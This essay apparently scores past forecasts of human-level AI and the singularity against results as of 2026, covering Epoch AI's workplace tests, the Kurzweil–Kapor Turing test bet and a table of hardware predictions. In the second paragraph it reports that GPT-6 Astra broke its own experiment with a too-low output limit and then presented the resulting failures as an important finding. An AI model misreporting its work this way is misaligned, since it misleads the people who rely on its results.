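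Ordinary office work is harder for AI models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI employees really do. Graders checked the work against the requirements a person would have to meet, and no model met that standard on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

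In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's charts. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% doesn't mean 65% of the way to automation, because the models may be meeting the easy requirements, and a person still has to find and fix the errors. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

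*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) is more generous. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. From a single request, it turned a small keyboard with no public instructions into a game console with six games. Asked for a business that would take its owner 20 minutes a month, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issue of a newsletter for equipment sellers. But when Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course from 1941, it failed to detect that its first version, though accurate, was joyless.

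The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest, because Mollick could reject a dull version and ask for another, while Hong and colleagues were testing whether AI could do the work unsupervised. Human-level AI, as defined here, has not arrived, but it is close enough that a forecast of 2029 no longer seems eccentric. "Human-level" is also arguably a poor description of AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis before it can reliably design a chart.

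### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The only formal test of any of these dates is Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test by the end of 2029, and the winner chooses a charity to receive the money. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, which are much stricter than most versions of the test:

- Three judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
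- At least two of the three judges have to conclude that the computer is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

All the candidates may lie about themselves, so the computer can invent a childhood. The people must not have enhanced their intelligence with machines. A committee of three chooses the judges and settles the details, with one member from each side and one neutral member.

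The ranking rule is harsh because even a perfect imitation's rank would depend on luck, and the computer could easily finish below two of the three people. Each session includes at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee may face an awkward decision.

The bet is still open. Either side can ask for an early session but has to find the money for it. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where Kurzweil's estimated chance of winning was 85% in October 2025.

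Computers have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In a study by researchers at UC San Diego, judges took a language model called LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The model's instructions mattered greatly. GPT-4o, used as a baseline, was taken for the human 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA is not more intelligent than GPT-4o, so short tests seem to measure how well a program imitates a person more than what it can do.

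Two hours with a determined judge should be a better test of ability, but the bet's result could still give the wrong answer to the question it was meant to settle. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's view that passing the test would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". But a system could fail because it is too quick and knows too much, or pass and still be unable to do an analyst's job.

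### Scoring the dates

The hardware forecasts did far better than the others. The table gives each main forecast and its result by December 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2004–2008 | supercomputer at 10¹⁴ ops | met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 2015–2024 | supercomputer at 10¹⁷ ops | met in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, by 2010 | supercomputer at 2 × 10¹⁶ ops | three years late |
| Moravec, by 2030 | $1,000 machine at 10¹³ ops | met by about 2017 |
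| Moravec, 2020s | cheap machine at 10¹⁴ ops | roughly met, with 16-bit numbers |
| Kurzweil, about 2023 | $1,000 machine at 2 × 10¹⁶ ops | missed |
| Clemmensen, before May 2006 | singularity | missed |
| *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, 2010–2014 | technology needed for a singularity | missed |
| Pearson, 2015 | human-level AI | missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2005–2020 | singularity | missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | singularity | missed |
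| Kurzweil, 2029 | human-level AI | open |
| Vinge, 2005–2030 | singularity | open |
| Eder, 2015–2030 | singularity | open |
| Bostrom, by 2033 (a "case") | superintelligence | open |
| Eder and the Extropian FAQ, 2035 | singularity | open |
| Kurzweil, 2045 | singularity | open |

Five forecasts of human-level AI, a singularity or the technology for one have failed, and no such forecast has come true yet. Harvey, the sceptic who offered to bet $10,000 against a singularity by 2010, would have won. All five failed forecasts were for dates 25 years away or less. Most of the dates in longer forecasts haven't arrived yet, so these failures don't show that the people who made longer forecasts were wiser.

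In 2010, Vinge defined the singularity as machines or people who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI in 2026 falls short of that in judgement and taste. His predicted range and Eder's both run to the end of 2030, so neither has failed yet. Worley reported a belief among Singularitarians that if there had been no singularity by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. If there has been no singularity and no disaster by the end of that year, they will have been wrong about more than the date.

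### Hardware on time, AI late

Most of the forecasters treated computing power as necessary for AI but not sufficient, so AI could be late even if the hardware arrived on time. The argument can be tested only if someone sets a limit on how long the software may take, because otherwise no delay would count against it.

If the software takes at most ten years once hardware matches the brain, the deadline for human-level AI depends on the brain estimate and the type of machine. Counting from when a supercomputer reached 10¹⁴ operations per second, human-level AI was due by 2015, and it did not arrive. Counting from when one reached 10¹⁷, it is due by 2028. If the ten years start when a cheap machine reaches 10¹⁴, the deadline is in the mid-2030s. This rules out the lowest brain estimate combined with the most expensive machine and a short wait for software, but slower combinations are still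 possible.

Programming also turned out to be more than a minor detail. Clemmensen thought in 1998 that the hardware for human-level AI might already be affordable, and some of Worley's Singularitarians agreed a few years later. Over more than two decades after that, researchers got vastly faster machines but still needed new kinds of neural network and enormous amounts of training.

Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 has a different problem, because it depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. He expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as all human brains together by the mid-2040s. If computing power per dollar instead keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2045, some 300 million times less than he expected. By his own estimate of the brain, a trillion dollars' worth of computers would then have about three times the computing power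 of humanity, rather than the billion times he expected. A singularity could still come by 2045 if AI speeds up its own development, but his calculation no longer gives that year.

Moravec's version has held up best. He argued that AI would take off when brain-scale computing became cheap, and dated that to the 2020s, the decade in which AI systems became useful for a wide range of intellectual work. Part of this is probably luck, because the systems of 2026 learned their abilities in data centres full of expensive chips, and companies built them without waiting for a brain-scale computer to cost $1,000. But he also imagined manufacturers training programs on very large computers and copying the results into cheaper machines, which is roughly what happened. He forecast a robot with a person's intellectual abilities by 2040, which is still fourteen years away.
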